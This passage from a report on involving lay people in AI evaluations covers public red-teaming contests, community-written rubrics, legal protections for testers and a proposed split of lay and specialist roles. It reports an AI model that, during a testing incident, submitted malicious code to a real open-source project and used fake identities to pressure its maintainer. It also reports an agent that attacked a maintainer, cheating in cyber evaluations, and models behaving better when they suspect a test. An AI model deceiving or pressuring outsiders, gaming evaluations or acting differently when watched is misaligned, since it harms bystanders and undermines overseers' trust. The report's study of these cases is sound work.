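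Members of Congress have made similar proposals. In December 2026 the news site Transformer described three major ones, none of them yet law, under which a regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These proposals would shift some decisions from companies to officials, who are at least answerable to voters.

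The European Union has gone further than California on outside testing. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Civil society groups commented on drafts of the code, but independent experts wrote it.

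None of these laws or proposals appears to give lay people a part in designing the tests. The European code comes closest. It lists surveys, community consultations and interviews with lay people as optional ways to gather information about a risk, but a developer could choose other methods on the list, such as expert interviews, and follow the code without consulting the public. A developer that did consult the public would still choose the tasks and thresholds itself.

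## What have members of the public contributed to AI testing so far?

Thousands of lay people have helped test AI models since 2023, mostly through public red-teaming. Participants usually tried to make a model misbehave or judged its answers, while others decided what the test was for. The tests dealt almost entirely with everyday harms such as bias and false information. No public project is known to have shaped a dangerous-capability evaluation.

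Public feedback can help a developer improve a system, for instance when volunteers find requests that get past a filter and the developer blocks them. It can also help the public oversee the developer, by letting people argue openly about what the system should do and who is responsible when it fails. One event can do both, but an event that only collects examples of the system failing helps the developer without giving the public any more control.

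### The contest at DEF CON

The largest event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Writing for the White House, which supported the event, Mislove (2023) described it in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* as the first public event of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations, about eight each, with eight language models. The participants included 220 community college students, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*.

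Participants chose from 21 challenges and competed to get past the models' safeguards. The most successful tricks were quite ordinary. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary, which reports that people succeeded by asking a model to play a role or write a story. They also got models to agree with false statements by sounding like an authority on the subject. The organisers warned that someone sharing their opinions in a normal conversation might accidentally get a model to agree with something false.

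The contest could not show which model was safest. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra filters, and the data did not identify which company's model had produced each answer. The contest also could not show how often ordinary users would encounter a failure, because participants were looking for failures. Similarly, the residents who sampled their air only when it smelled bad could not show how polluted it usually was.

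*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 26 people involved in red-teaming and observations of three public events. One practitioner compared red-teaming to a rapid Covid test, because a positive result probably means there is a problem but a negative one is little reassurance.

Arati Prabhakar, then the White House's science adviser, argued that a model's output depends on what people ask, so it "matters a lot" who does the red-teaming (OPB's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (2023)). That is a good reason to invite a wider range of people, but participants in the DEF CON contest could only attempt challenges that the organisers had set. The cybersecurity challenges came closest to a severe danger, but getting past a model's safeguards does not show whether the model could help a novice carry out an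 attack. AI Village, one of the three groups that ran the contest, later wrote that the contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws" (AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*).

### How participants changed the rules in 2024

The next contest, in August 2024, was more like a real evaluation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. They checked it against a model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too strong, and participants had to show where OLMo fell short of them. A panel of staff from the institute and a partner organisation judged 200 reports and paid out $7,400.

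Many participants submitted a single request that had produced a harmful answer. The panel rejected these because one failure doesn't prove a systematic flaw. If a developer states in a model card that a filter misses 2 per cent of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 unrelated ones has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one through, so a single success adds nothing to that disclosure. To show a systematic flaw, a participant would need to find a type of request that gets through much more often.

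To keep people interested, the panel began paying $50 for striking single failures, alongside $500 for systematic ones. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, which are requests worded to hide a harmful purpose, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer resented both the early rejections and the later restriction, but kept going and learned to document systematic failures. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the money.

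Participants had therefore changed what counted as a result, but only through their behaviour, because the panel made both decisions. Their reports also helped the panel find a mistake in its own set-up. The panel had expected OLMo's filter to be stricter, but when the filter detected a harmful request, it only sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse.

AI Village concluded from the 2024 contest that a faulty evaluation could give false assurance about a model. For its third event, it planned to pay people who found gaps or errors in the evaluations themselves. This is a more direct way for outsiders to change a test, but finding a mistake in an evaluation's code or data takes considerable skill, so it would suit lay experts better than most members of the public. Correcting a test also doesn't give anyone a say in its purpose.

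### Tests that need local knowledge

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a research group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, tested what five AI models told American voters. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* explains that more than 40 people took part, including state and local election officials and specialists in AI and elections. They judged half of the answers inaccurate. They also rated more than a third incomplete, harmful or both, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*.

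Many of the officials were presumably not experts on language models, but they knew election rules well enough to catch errors that a voter could easily miss. Nevada lets people register on election day, yet four of the five models said registration closed weeks earlier. The state's top election official, Francisco Aguilar, took part in the test and told Fortune (2024) that the result "scared" him.

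The group rated only 130 answers, an average of 26 for each model, and did not claim that the answers were representative. A model that gets half of such questions wrong could easily score anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent on a sample of 26. The results are therefore better evidence that these models made serious errors than of which one was worst. The project also served public oversight more directly than the DEF CON contests, because people outside the AI companies designed the test and published every answer and rating.

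Adversarial Nibbler, which began in July 2023, was aimed more at improving AI systems. The organisers asked members of the public to find innocent-looking requests that made an image generator produce harmful pictures. For example, a filter that blocks the word "blood" might allow a request for a picture of someone lying in red paint. Participants also labelled the harm in the pictures. This gave developers examples that their own staff might not have thought of, but the organisers had already decided what participants should look for.

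In February 2024 the non-profit SeedAI and a local group, Black Tech Street, held an event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Black Tech Street's founder wanted more Black residents to work in technology. Before the event, the Black Wall Street Times (2024) reported that they made up 6 per cent of the city's technology workers. Participants looked for failures in AI and tried out practical uses. In one challenge, they used a language model to plan the launch of their own business, including its finances and marketing. The event gave residents a chance to learn about and discuss AI, but there is little sign that it changed how anyone tests a model.

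Later that year Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence, another of the DEF CON organisers, ran a similar exercise across Asia. More than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Local speakers were well suited to this because a developer elsewhere might not recognise an insult in Thai or Tamil.

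### When a community writes the criteria

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test over which members of the public had more influence. The researchers wanted to score AI-generated pictures of objects that matter to particular communities, using a rubric, or list of scoring criteria. AI companies often have another AI model write the rubric. The researchers instead asked for criteria from ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala.

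In hour-long online workshops, participants discussed pictures of two objects from their community, such as a guide cane or a Keralan racing boat. The researchers described the pictures aloud to those who could not see them. Participants said whether each picture was fit to show the public, and why, and then listed what a good picture must include. The researchers turned the participants' answers into yes-or-no criteria, and a picture had to meet all of them to pass. For a guide cane, the criteria included a long stick with white sections, a tip at the bottom and no crooked handle.

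The participants knew things that an AI model got wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing by touch, it required a display for "visual feedback", which is of no use to a blind user. This is the most convincing example of the substantive argument for participation, because the mistake would have affected every score.

The researchers still made important choices themselves. They picked the objects, although members of the team belonged to the communities concerned. They also left out criteria on which participants disagreed, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape. This mattered because participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures. The finished rubrics matched the majority's verdict on more than 80 per cent of those pictures, but the researchers had used the same verdicts to write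 the rubrics.

Automating the scoring caused further problems. The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 50 new pictures of each object, and compared its verdicts with those of the researcher who had led the relevant workshops. For the racing boat, the researcher rejected all 50 pictures, while GPT-4o passed about 17 per cent of them. Their 83 per cent agreement was lower than a program would have achieved by rejecting every picture. A newer model might do better, but a community can write good criteria and still get bad scores if nobody checks how a machine applies them.

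Lay people can also suggest which harms to test for. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 295 people in the United States about possible uses of AI, including how each might fail or be misused. Respondents raised concerns that complemented experts' lists, such as people losing trust in institutions, but the survey did not lead to a test.

Nobody seems to have used community-written criteria to test AI for a severe danger. Blind people know what a guide cane should look like because they use one, but hardly anyone has comparable experience of making a virus. Lay people would therefore have less to add on whether a model's instructions for making one would work.

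### What participants thought of the experience

Testers often didn't know what would become of their work, and organisations rarely told contract testers what they had done with the findings. One contract tester told Singh and colleagues that it "wasn't clear what could be changed", apart from perhaps the content policy and safety filters. Findings are hard to act on partly for technical reasons. Developers usually can't fix a model's behaviour with a single patch, and retraining a large model costs millions of dollars.

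A community college student at the 2023 contest, whom Singh and colleagues call Zuri, liked the idea of shifting power over AI but worried that people might give away personal information without realising it. She said the companies appeared to be listening to communities while "they're just harvesting data". Her suspicion had some basis, because the organisers made the conversations available and suggested that companies use them to test their models, though outside researchers could use them too.

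Similar complaints apply to websites such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. sarin and Bao argue in *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations* that companies and researchers call such projects democratic, but most contributors have little control over how developers use their ratings. Without that control, recruiting more people mainly gives developers more free labour. Bounties like those for testing OLMo partly address the complaint about unpaid work, but not the lack of control.

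Some of the tasks at Greenwood were too advanced. One participant put the skill level in the room at "level zero to level one" and wanted organisers to build up more gradually. A beginner who is struggling to use a model is unlikely to notice what is wrong with the test.

One organiser thought most people do not want to be involved in technical details and "just want to be protected". That may well be true, but someone still has to decide how much protection is enough.

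AI companies have had little reason to share that decision. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that public participation was expensive, gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies. The interviews came before the public contests, but Singh and colleagues found a similar limit in 2025. The public could test systems that companies had already built, but could not shape those still in development.

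### Who can test a model without permission

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and test it, much as anyone can sample the air outside a refinery. The developer cannot refuse access or watch what the tester does. Testers can keep a copy so that others can repeat the test on exactly the same model, and they can try to remove the model's safeguards, as a company's own evaluators do.

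The largest open-weight models need computers that cost far more than an air-sampling bucket. Testing an open-weight model also doesn't show what another company's closed model can do, just as an air sample from one town doesn't show what people are breathing in the next town.

People who test a closed model must do so on its developer's terms. An ordinary account may be enough to test for everyday harms, and three of the five models in the election test were closed. Dangerous capabilities are harder to test this way, because a volunteer who asks a model for help with growing a virus or breaking into a network is sending the requests that the developer is trying to block. The developer may have no easy way to tell the volunteer from a criminal.

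Singh and colleagues warned in 2025 that US law did not protect people who test AI models in good faith. A company could suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. An AI developer can therefore prevent the testing itself, whereas Louisiana's air-monitoring law restricts what residents can do with a reading after they take it.

Legal protection was still only a proposal in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended "safe harbours" for auditors and independent researchers who followed published testing rules, reported flaws responsibly and did not take or misuse sensitive information. These would not give blanket immunity, and in a dispute testers would have to show that they had met the conditions.

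Some conditions are necessary, or criminals could claim to be researchers. But volunteers can't be sure they will meet those conditions if that is decided only after they have done the testing. An evaluation company can pay a lawyer to check its plans, while a community group might decide not to take the risk.

*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies could, without waiting for a law, publish explicit permission to test their models, provide a channel for reporting many kinds of harm and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws. Software companies already do much of this for security researchers, who commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

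A promise of this kind would help volunteers who fear losing their accounts, but the company would write the terms and could later change them. Volunteers also wouldn't necessarily get a version of the model without its safeguards, which contracted evaluators sometimes get, so they would learn little from a refusal about what the model can do.

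## Which choices in an AI capability evaluation could non-experts make?

Volunteers have mostly followed other people's plans when testing AI models. In a test that Britain's AISI ran in July 2026, an AI model tried to deceive a software developer who was not involved. That incident shows why outsiders might want a say in how tests are planned.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that staff ran 122 times, using seven models and two practice networks. To measure the most the models could do, staff gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. In ten runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

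In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and offer to change. It also created several false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

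AISI's staff had the skills to build a practice network, but that didn't entitle them to decide how much risk a stranger should bear for a measurement. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate such models safely. Maintainers clearly have a claim to take part in that conversation.

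The table sorts seven choices by the principle suggested earlier, that specialists judge the evidence while the people affected judge the aims and which errors would be worse. Evaluators would have to follow lay decisions. They would also have to respond to lay advice, but could reject it.

| Choice | Lay people decide | Lay people advise | Leave to specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to outsiders | Whether a test may expose people who haven't agreed, and on what terms | How the test might reach them | Building and checking the barriers |
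| Which harms to test for | Which plausible harms come first | Harms that specialists have missed | Whether a model could cause each harm, and how to measure it |
| How much risk is tolerable | The smallest rise in danger that a test must be able to detect | Whether the measure reflects what they meant | How many people or runs that requires |
| Whose skills form the baseline | Nothing | What ordinary people know and use | Recruiting and scoring |
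| When to stop | Which events must end a test, agreed beforehand | When testing should resume | Action during an emergency, and statistical stopping rules |
| What to publish | What the public should get by default | Whether the reasons for secrecy are convincing | Which details are dangerous |
| How to read an unclear result | Which error to avoid while the doubt lasts, agreed beforehand | Explanations worth checking | What the evidence shows |

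### Risks to people outside the test

AISI could not have asked the maintainer for consent, because nobody knew which project the model would choose. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) explains that Mythos 5 detected a machine in the practice network contacting GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. It then searched GitHub for a project it inferred the machine downloaded software from.

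US regulators face a similar problem in emergency medicine, where an unconscious patient can't agree to join a trial. Since 1996 they have allowed some emergency trials without consent if researchers first consult representatives of the local community and inform the public. The trial must also offer the patient some prospect of benefit. The maintainer had nothing to gain directly from AISI's test, so the case for testing without consent was weaker.

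A maintainers' representative could have set terms for the test, though not consented for an individual maintainer. The representative could have started with an obvious question, why the models needed the open internet. AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. A connection that permitted downloads but blocked new accounts, messages and code submissions would have met much of that need. In August AISI said it already used finely adjusted network controls in all its other evaluations.

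The representative might also have asked AISI to tell the models to leave outsiders alone. AISI hadn't done this because the need for it had not been clear. The instruction would have been easy to add, but it might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, starting from a summary of the model's earlier work. When they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. An instruction at the start of the task might have worked better, since these replays began when the model was about to submit the malicious code. But a representative would have been right to ask for a technical barrier as well. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

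A representative could also have required live monitoring by someone with the power to stop the test, a contact at GitHub who knew about the test, and a promise to tell affected people quickly and help them clean up. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI didn't discover it until the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI did work with GitHub to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users it had contacted, but only after the event.

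Such a list is easy to write with hindsight, but maintainers already had reason to worry. Earlier in 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind. Anthropic cites the case as a warning sign.

AISI had warnings too. A week before it discovered the incident, it reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It later admitted that it had accepted the risks of internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. When the news came out, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote, "It happened again." A maintainers' representative might have known no more than AISI's staff, but would have had a stronger reason to press them about the risks.

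The strictest condition would have been to run the test entirely in simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes such a test. AI systems imitated the websites and other services that the model tried to reach, so no outsider was at risk. But in 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning described the responses as fabricated, so the model might behave differently on the real internet.

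Results from other models were clearer. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of the simulated runs, which suggests that AISI could have discovered the behaviour without endangering anyone. However, AISI designed these simulations after learning from the incident what to look for. That is probably the best argument for allowing some live tests, and people like the maintainer should hear it before they decide whether to accept the risk.

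### Which harms come first

AISI's July challenge measured how well models could hack into a practice network. Its most alarming result was that a model would deceive strangers during the challenge, and AISI later wrote a separate test for such deception. Lay people could suggest harms to test for before an incident happens. Maintainers know, for example, that fake contributors waste their time and make them suspicious of genuine newcomers, even if no malicious code gets through. An evaluator who counted only successful attacks would miss these harms.

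Lay people are less able to judge whether a model could cause a particular harm at all. If they rank dangers by how frightening they sound, evaluators might spend their few days with a new model testing for something impossible. Specialists should draw up the list of plausible harms and explain why they rejected any that lay people proposed. Lay people could then choose the order in which to test for them. Whether to test first for a likely increase in fraud or a very unlikely epidemic depends partly on how bad each would be, and virologists are no better qualified than lay people to judge how bad fraud is.

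Specialists could still undermine that decision by choosing a poor measure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American system for directing extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers used patients' medical costs to measure how ill they were. But Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs. If a lay panel had told the developers to help the sickest people first, the developers could have believed they were doing so.

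This is a serious objection to dividing choices into values and techniques. The developers were worried about bias, yet they didn't notice that their chosen measure would cause it. A lay panel should therefore meet again once specialists have chosen a measure, and the specialists should explain in plain language whom or what it might miss. Specialists can't explain a problem they haven't noticed, but a panel member who has gone without treatment because of the cost might notice it.

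### How much risk to tolerate

The Cambridge laboratory trial could not rule out a doubling of amateurs' success. Whether its results are reassuring depends on how large a rise the public would tolerate. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend setting such limits in advance. Evaluators should then call a result safe only if the data show the effect is within those limits, not merely because they found no significant difference.

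Regulators already set numerical limits for other hazards. Since 2001 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has treated a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death as the most an industry should impose on a member of the public. On its own, this limit would be a poor guide to AI. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI-assisted epidemic that would kill one person in a hundred. Each person's yearly risk of dying in it is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. That risk just meets the limit, but the epidemic would kill about 80 million people.

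The HSE is stricter about large accidents. It regards the risk from a single industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year. People can have a reasonable view on how much worse it is to lose many lives at once without knowing any virology.

Psychologists have found that people can give meaningful answers about acceptable risk. In a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how much risk would be acceptable. They generally thought existing risks were too high, but would accept higher risks from technologies they considered more beneficial. The group was small and unrepresentative, and it's harder to judge a danger that nobody has experienced. Surveys about AI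 often measure how worried people are, but an evaluator can't work out from that how large a rise in danger to look for.

A citizens' assembly might give a more useful answer, because its members have time to hear evidence and argue. They could discuss what society should protect and how much danger it should accept, and these discussions would not have to delay any particular test. They would be poorly placed to work out why a model had misbehaved, because that takes specialist knowledge, speed and sometimes access to dangerous information.

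The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is good evidence that citizens can think carefully about how to share the burden of a policy, but weaker evidence that they can set a numerical limit on risk. In 2019 and 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a socially just way. They debated who should bear the burden and produced detailed proposals, but the government had given them the 40 per cent target.

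Members of an assembly would need to understand what one in 5,000 means and that a trial can never rule out every possible rise in danger, but they wouldn't need to understand how a language model works. If they first answered that no increase was acceptable, evaluators would have to show them how much larger and slower a trial would need to be to detect smaller increases. The assembly could then choose a limit that evaluators could test, or decide that a model needs stronger safeguards regardless of the result.

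### Whose skills count as ordinary

To measure how much an AI model helps amateurs, evaluators have to decide what amateurs can do without it. Vaccaro and colleagues say the comparison group should have search engines, documentation and the other resources people normally use. Otherwise the group will do badly and the model will look more dangerous than it is. Lay people can name those resources, such as instructional videos, hobby forums, a friend who works in a laboratory, or a free chatbot from last year.

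Giving the comparison group last year's chatbot could change the result a great deal. Suppose 4 per cent of amateurs succeed at a task with only a search engine, 8 per cent with a search engine and last year's chatbot, and 12 per cent with a search engine and the new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with search alone, but raises it by only half compared with the old chatbot. Evaluators can report both comparisons if they recruit a third group, so lay people don't have to choose between them.

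This is why the table gives lay people only an advisory role here. What people know and use is a matter of fact, which evaluators can check with a survey. Lay advice is also limited because a typical member of the public is not a typical attacker. Police officers probably know more about how a determined criminal would spend six months preparing a crime.

Consulting lay people need not delay large trials with human participants much, because these trials already take months to plan, run and analyse. One description of ordinary skills could also be used for several models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a new model's scores on cheaper tests to predict how much it would help people. Evaluators would then run human trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted effect exceeded a limit, which lay people could also help set.

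### When to stop

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's staff began examining the model's activity within minutes of the security alert and had ended all the runs within an hour. No lay panel could have met in that time, and waiting for one would have been reckless.

But a panel could have agreed on a rule months earlier, for example that any contact between a model and a person outside the test must end the run. If a monitoring system had applied that rule, AISI might have stopped the activity on 25 July. Staff would still act immediately in an emergency, but within limits that other people had helped to set. Specialists would need to check each proposed rule against records of past tests, because an overly sensitive rule could stop almost every run over a harmless download.

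Deciding when to resume testing is less urgent. AISI's pause after the incident lasted about two months for most of the affected tests, and it could have used that time to ask maintainers what they would need before accepting more tests. Specialists would still have to judge whether the new controls worked. During a long pause, however, companies may release new models before AISI can test them fully.

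Lay people could also use such a pause to review whether AISI had acted properly. AISI planned an independent review by METR, whose staff have the technical knowledge to assess AISI's procedures. A group that included maintainers would be better placed to judge whether AISI should have exposed them to the risk at all.

Some decisions about when to stop testing are mainly statistical. AISI has published a tool that keeps testing a model where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Lay people can't improve this calculation, but how precise is "enough" depends on how large a rise in danger they are willing to miss. AISI has also found that models can do more when evaluators let them use more computing power, so an evaluator who stops early to save money may underestimate what a model can do.

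### What to publish

Evaluators can't safely publish working attack code or detailed instructions for growing a virus. These are information hazards, meaning true information that could lead to harm if others learn it. But evaluators can often separate the dangerous details from what the public needs to know. After the July incident, AISI disclosed the number of runs, the settings, what the models had tried to do and its own mistakes, so readers could judge its conduct without seeing working malicious code. Evaluators could likewise publish the aim, size, limits and results of a biology trial while leaving out laboratory instructions.

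This separation is sometimes difficult. If evaluators announce that a model is good at a dangerous task, criminals learn which model to try. AI may also make it riskier to publish partial descriptions. In October 2026 AISI reported on whether coding agents could recreate published biological AI tools from limited information. Lay people usually can't tell whether a detail would help an attacker, so specialists should judge that. Lay people could decide what evaluators must publish by default, including any harm to outsiders, and require a written reason for each omission.

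Someone then has to check those reasons. For their investigation of the July incident, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organisation read the full records, while a larger group read versions without sensitive information. AISI also agreed to share the records with METR. After separate incidents in its own testing, Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement that gave METR access to records and let employees share confidential information with METR. These organisations can evidently let outsiders see confidential information under agreed conditions.

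A few vetted lay members could read the redacted records on similar terms. English courts already vet jurors in some national security trials where the judge hears part of the evidence in private. Lay members could also read the plan that evaluators wrote before the test. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to store such plans in a restricted archive and have independent experts review the methods before anyone collects data. With access to the archive, lay members could check whether the evaluators later changed the limit or ignored a stopping rule.

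Vetted lay members wouldn't need to see the malicious code or the virus protocol. If they suspected that evaluators had removed a passage because it was embarrassing, they could choose a second specialist to read it. But they might be unable to explain to everyone else why they were satisfied, so the public would have to trust them as well as the evaluators.

### What to do when the result is unclear

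After the July incident, AISI's researchers wanted to know why Mythos 5 had treated a real maintainer as part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues added evidence that the maintainer was real to the summary of the model's earlier work, then either let the model continue in simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four changes to the summary, the model usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After 16 changes, it still attacked in every simulated replay they observed.

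Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers think the model was engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue with its task. They also acknowledge relying heavily on the model's own written reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

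Results for newer Anthropic models are harder to interpret. In one set of simulated runs, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 60 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The newer models may be safer, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing them, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI's researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models didn't suspect a test.

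An assembly can't settle this by voting, but somebody has to decide what to do in the meantime. Suppose holding back a safe model costs society 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous one costs L units. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − p, while releasing it has an expected cost of p × L. Holding it back is therefore better when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + L)

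If releasing a dangerous model is 9 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the company should hold a model back when the probability that it is dangerous is above 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit falls to 1 per cent. Specialists would estimate that probability, and lay people would decide how much worse the first mistake is than the second.

In practice, the division is less clear. Specialists who disagree about why the newer models behaved better will also disagree about p. L depends partly on how much damage a dangerous model would do, which specialists must also estimate. Specialists could also influence the decision by reporting a low p, so they should publish the range of their estimates and their reasons. Lay people should choose L before they see the results, because afterwards everyone will know which company would benefit from a higher or lower L.

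Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. That is a sensible precaution after a model attacked a real person while calling them simulated. A rule that dismissed all good behaviour by models that recognise a test would have much greater drawbacks. A company might have to hold back a safe and useful model indefinitely because evaluators could find no test that it failed to recognise. Lay people who chose this rule would also need to decide when it should expire, or what other evidence they would accept.

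## What body could give non-experts real influence over AI evaluations?

Lay people can't make any of these choices unless somebody recruits them, shows them the evidence and makes evaluators act on what they decide. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did all of this in 1976, after news got out that Harvard planned a laboratory for moving genes between organisms. The technique, called recombinant DNA, was new, and biologists disagreed about whether an altered microbe could escape and make people ill.

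After two crowded hearings, the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would try to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of biologists because he would struggle to find any without preconceived views. He instead chose nine residents, whom Cramer lists in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. They included a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. None did biological research, but they were hardly a cross-section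 of the city, since two had sat on its council. The health commissioner, whom Sullivan had made chairman, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

Sullivan gave the board two months, and it took more than four. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The witnesses included officials of the NIH, which funded the research, as well as laboratory technicians and activists who opposed it. The board could request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees, and it could hire consultants if Sullivan approved.

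In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH's guidelines, with some extra conditions. Scientists in laboratories at the second-highest of four containment levels would have to use a weakened bacterium that rarely survives outside the lab. The universities would have to watch for escapes, and the city would set up a permanent committee to oversee the work. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the rule about weakened bacteria came from a University of Michigan study. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rule strict enough for the most dangerous class of experiments. But he and George Wald, a leading opponent, praised the board's work.

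The council made the recommendations law that February. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Mayor Alfred Vellucci lost a vote on the complete ban he wanted, then supported the board's version.

This is good evidence that lay people can handle a technical dispute if they have enough time and hear from experts who disagree. Sheldon Krimsky, a board member who commented alongside Park and Thacher (1977) in *Dealing With Experts*, recalled that some members doubted whether the results of safety tests done under ideal conditions would apply in an ordinary laboratory. The Cumbrian farmers made the same kind of objection about penned sheep. There is less evidence that the board's rules made anyone safer, because recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis anywhere, including in places with looser rules.

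The board also overlooked deliberate misuse of the technique. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says people ignored that possibility and worried almost entirely about accidents. Sullivan had asked the board about containment, compliance and accidents, and it answered those questions. An AI panel with such narrow instructions could do careful work and still miss most of the danger, because deliberate misuse is a central concern with AI.

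The permanent committee still exists, and Cambridge Day (2026) reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. Biogen, one of the first to arrive, told the committee's current chairman that the established review process was part of the city's appeal. The chairman is not a neutral source, but the companies have clearly been able to operate under the rules.

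### Two seats on a biosafety committee

Since 1976, institutions that the NIH funds have generally needed a biosafety committee to approve recombinant DNA experiments. At least two committee members must come from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Unlike the members of Cambridge's board, they are chosen by the institution whose research they review.

Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) describes how poorly this has often worked. In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond asked 390 committees for their minutes. Many universities refused, and some did not seem to have a working committee. Undark asked eight institutions around New York City for minutes and had received none six weeks later. The NIH told Undark that it doesn't audit the committees. Community members are often scientists or biosafety experts. Zach Adelman, who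 once chaired Virginia Tech's committee, doubted that community participation worked as the NIH had intended at any institution.

Undark did see one outside member make a useful challenge. At Columbia University, a community member with expertise in clinical research questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study two dangerous coronaviruses had good enough procedures to keep them apart. An outsider with relevant training can improve a protocol, which is the substantive argument for participation, but doesn't necessarily bring the neighbours' views.

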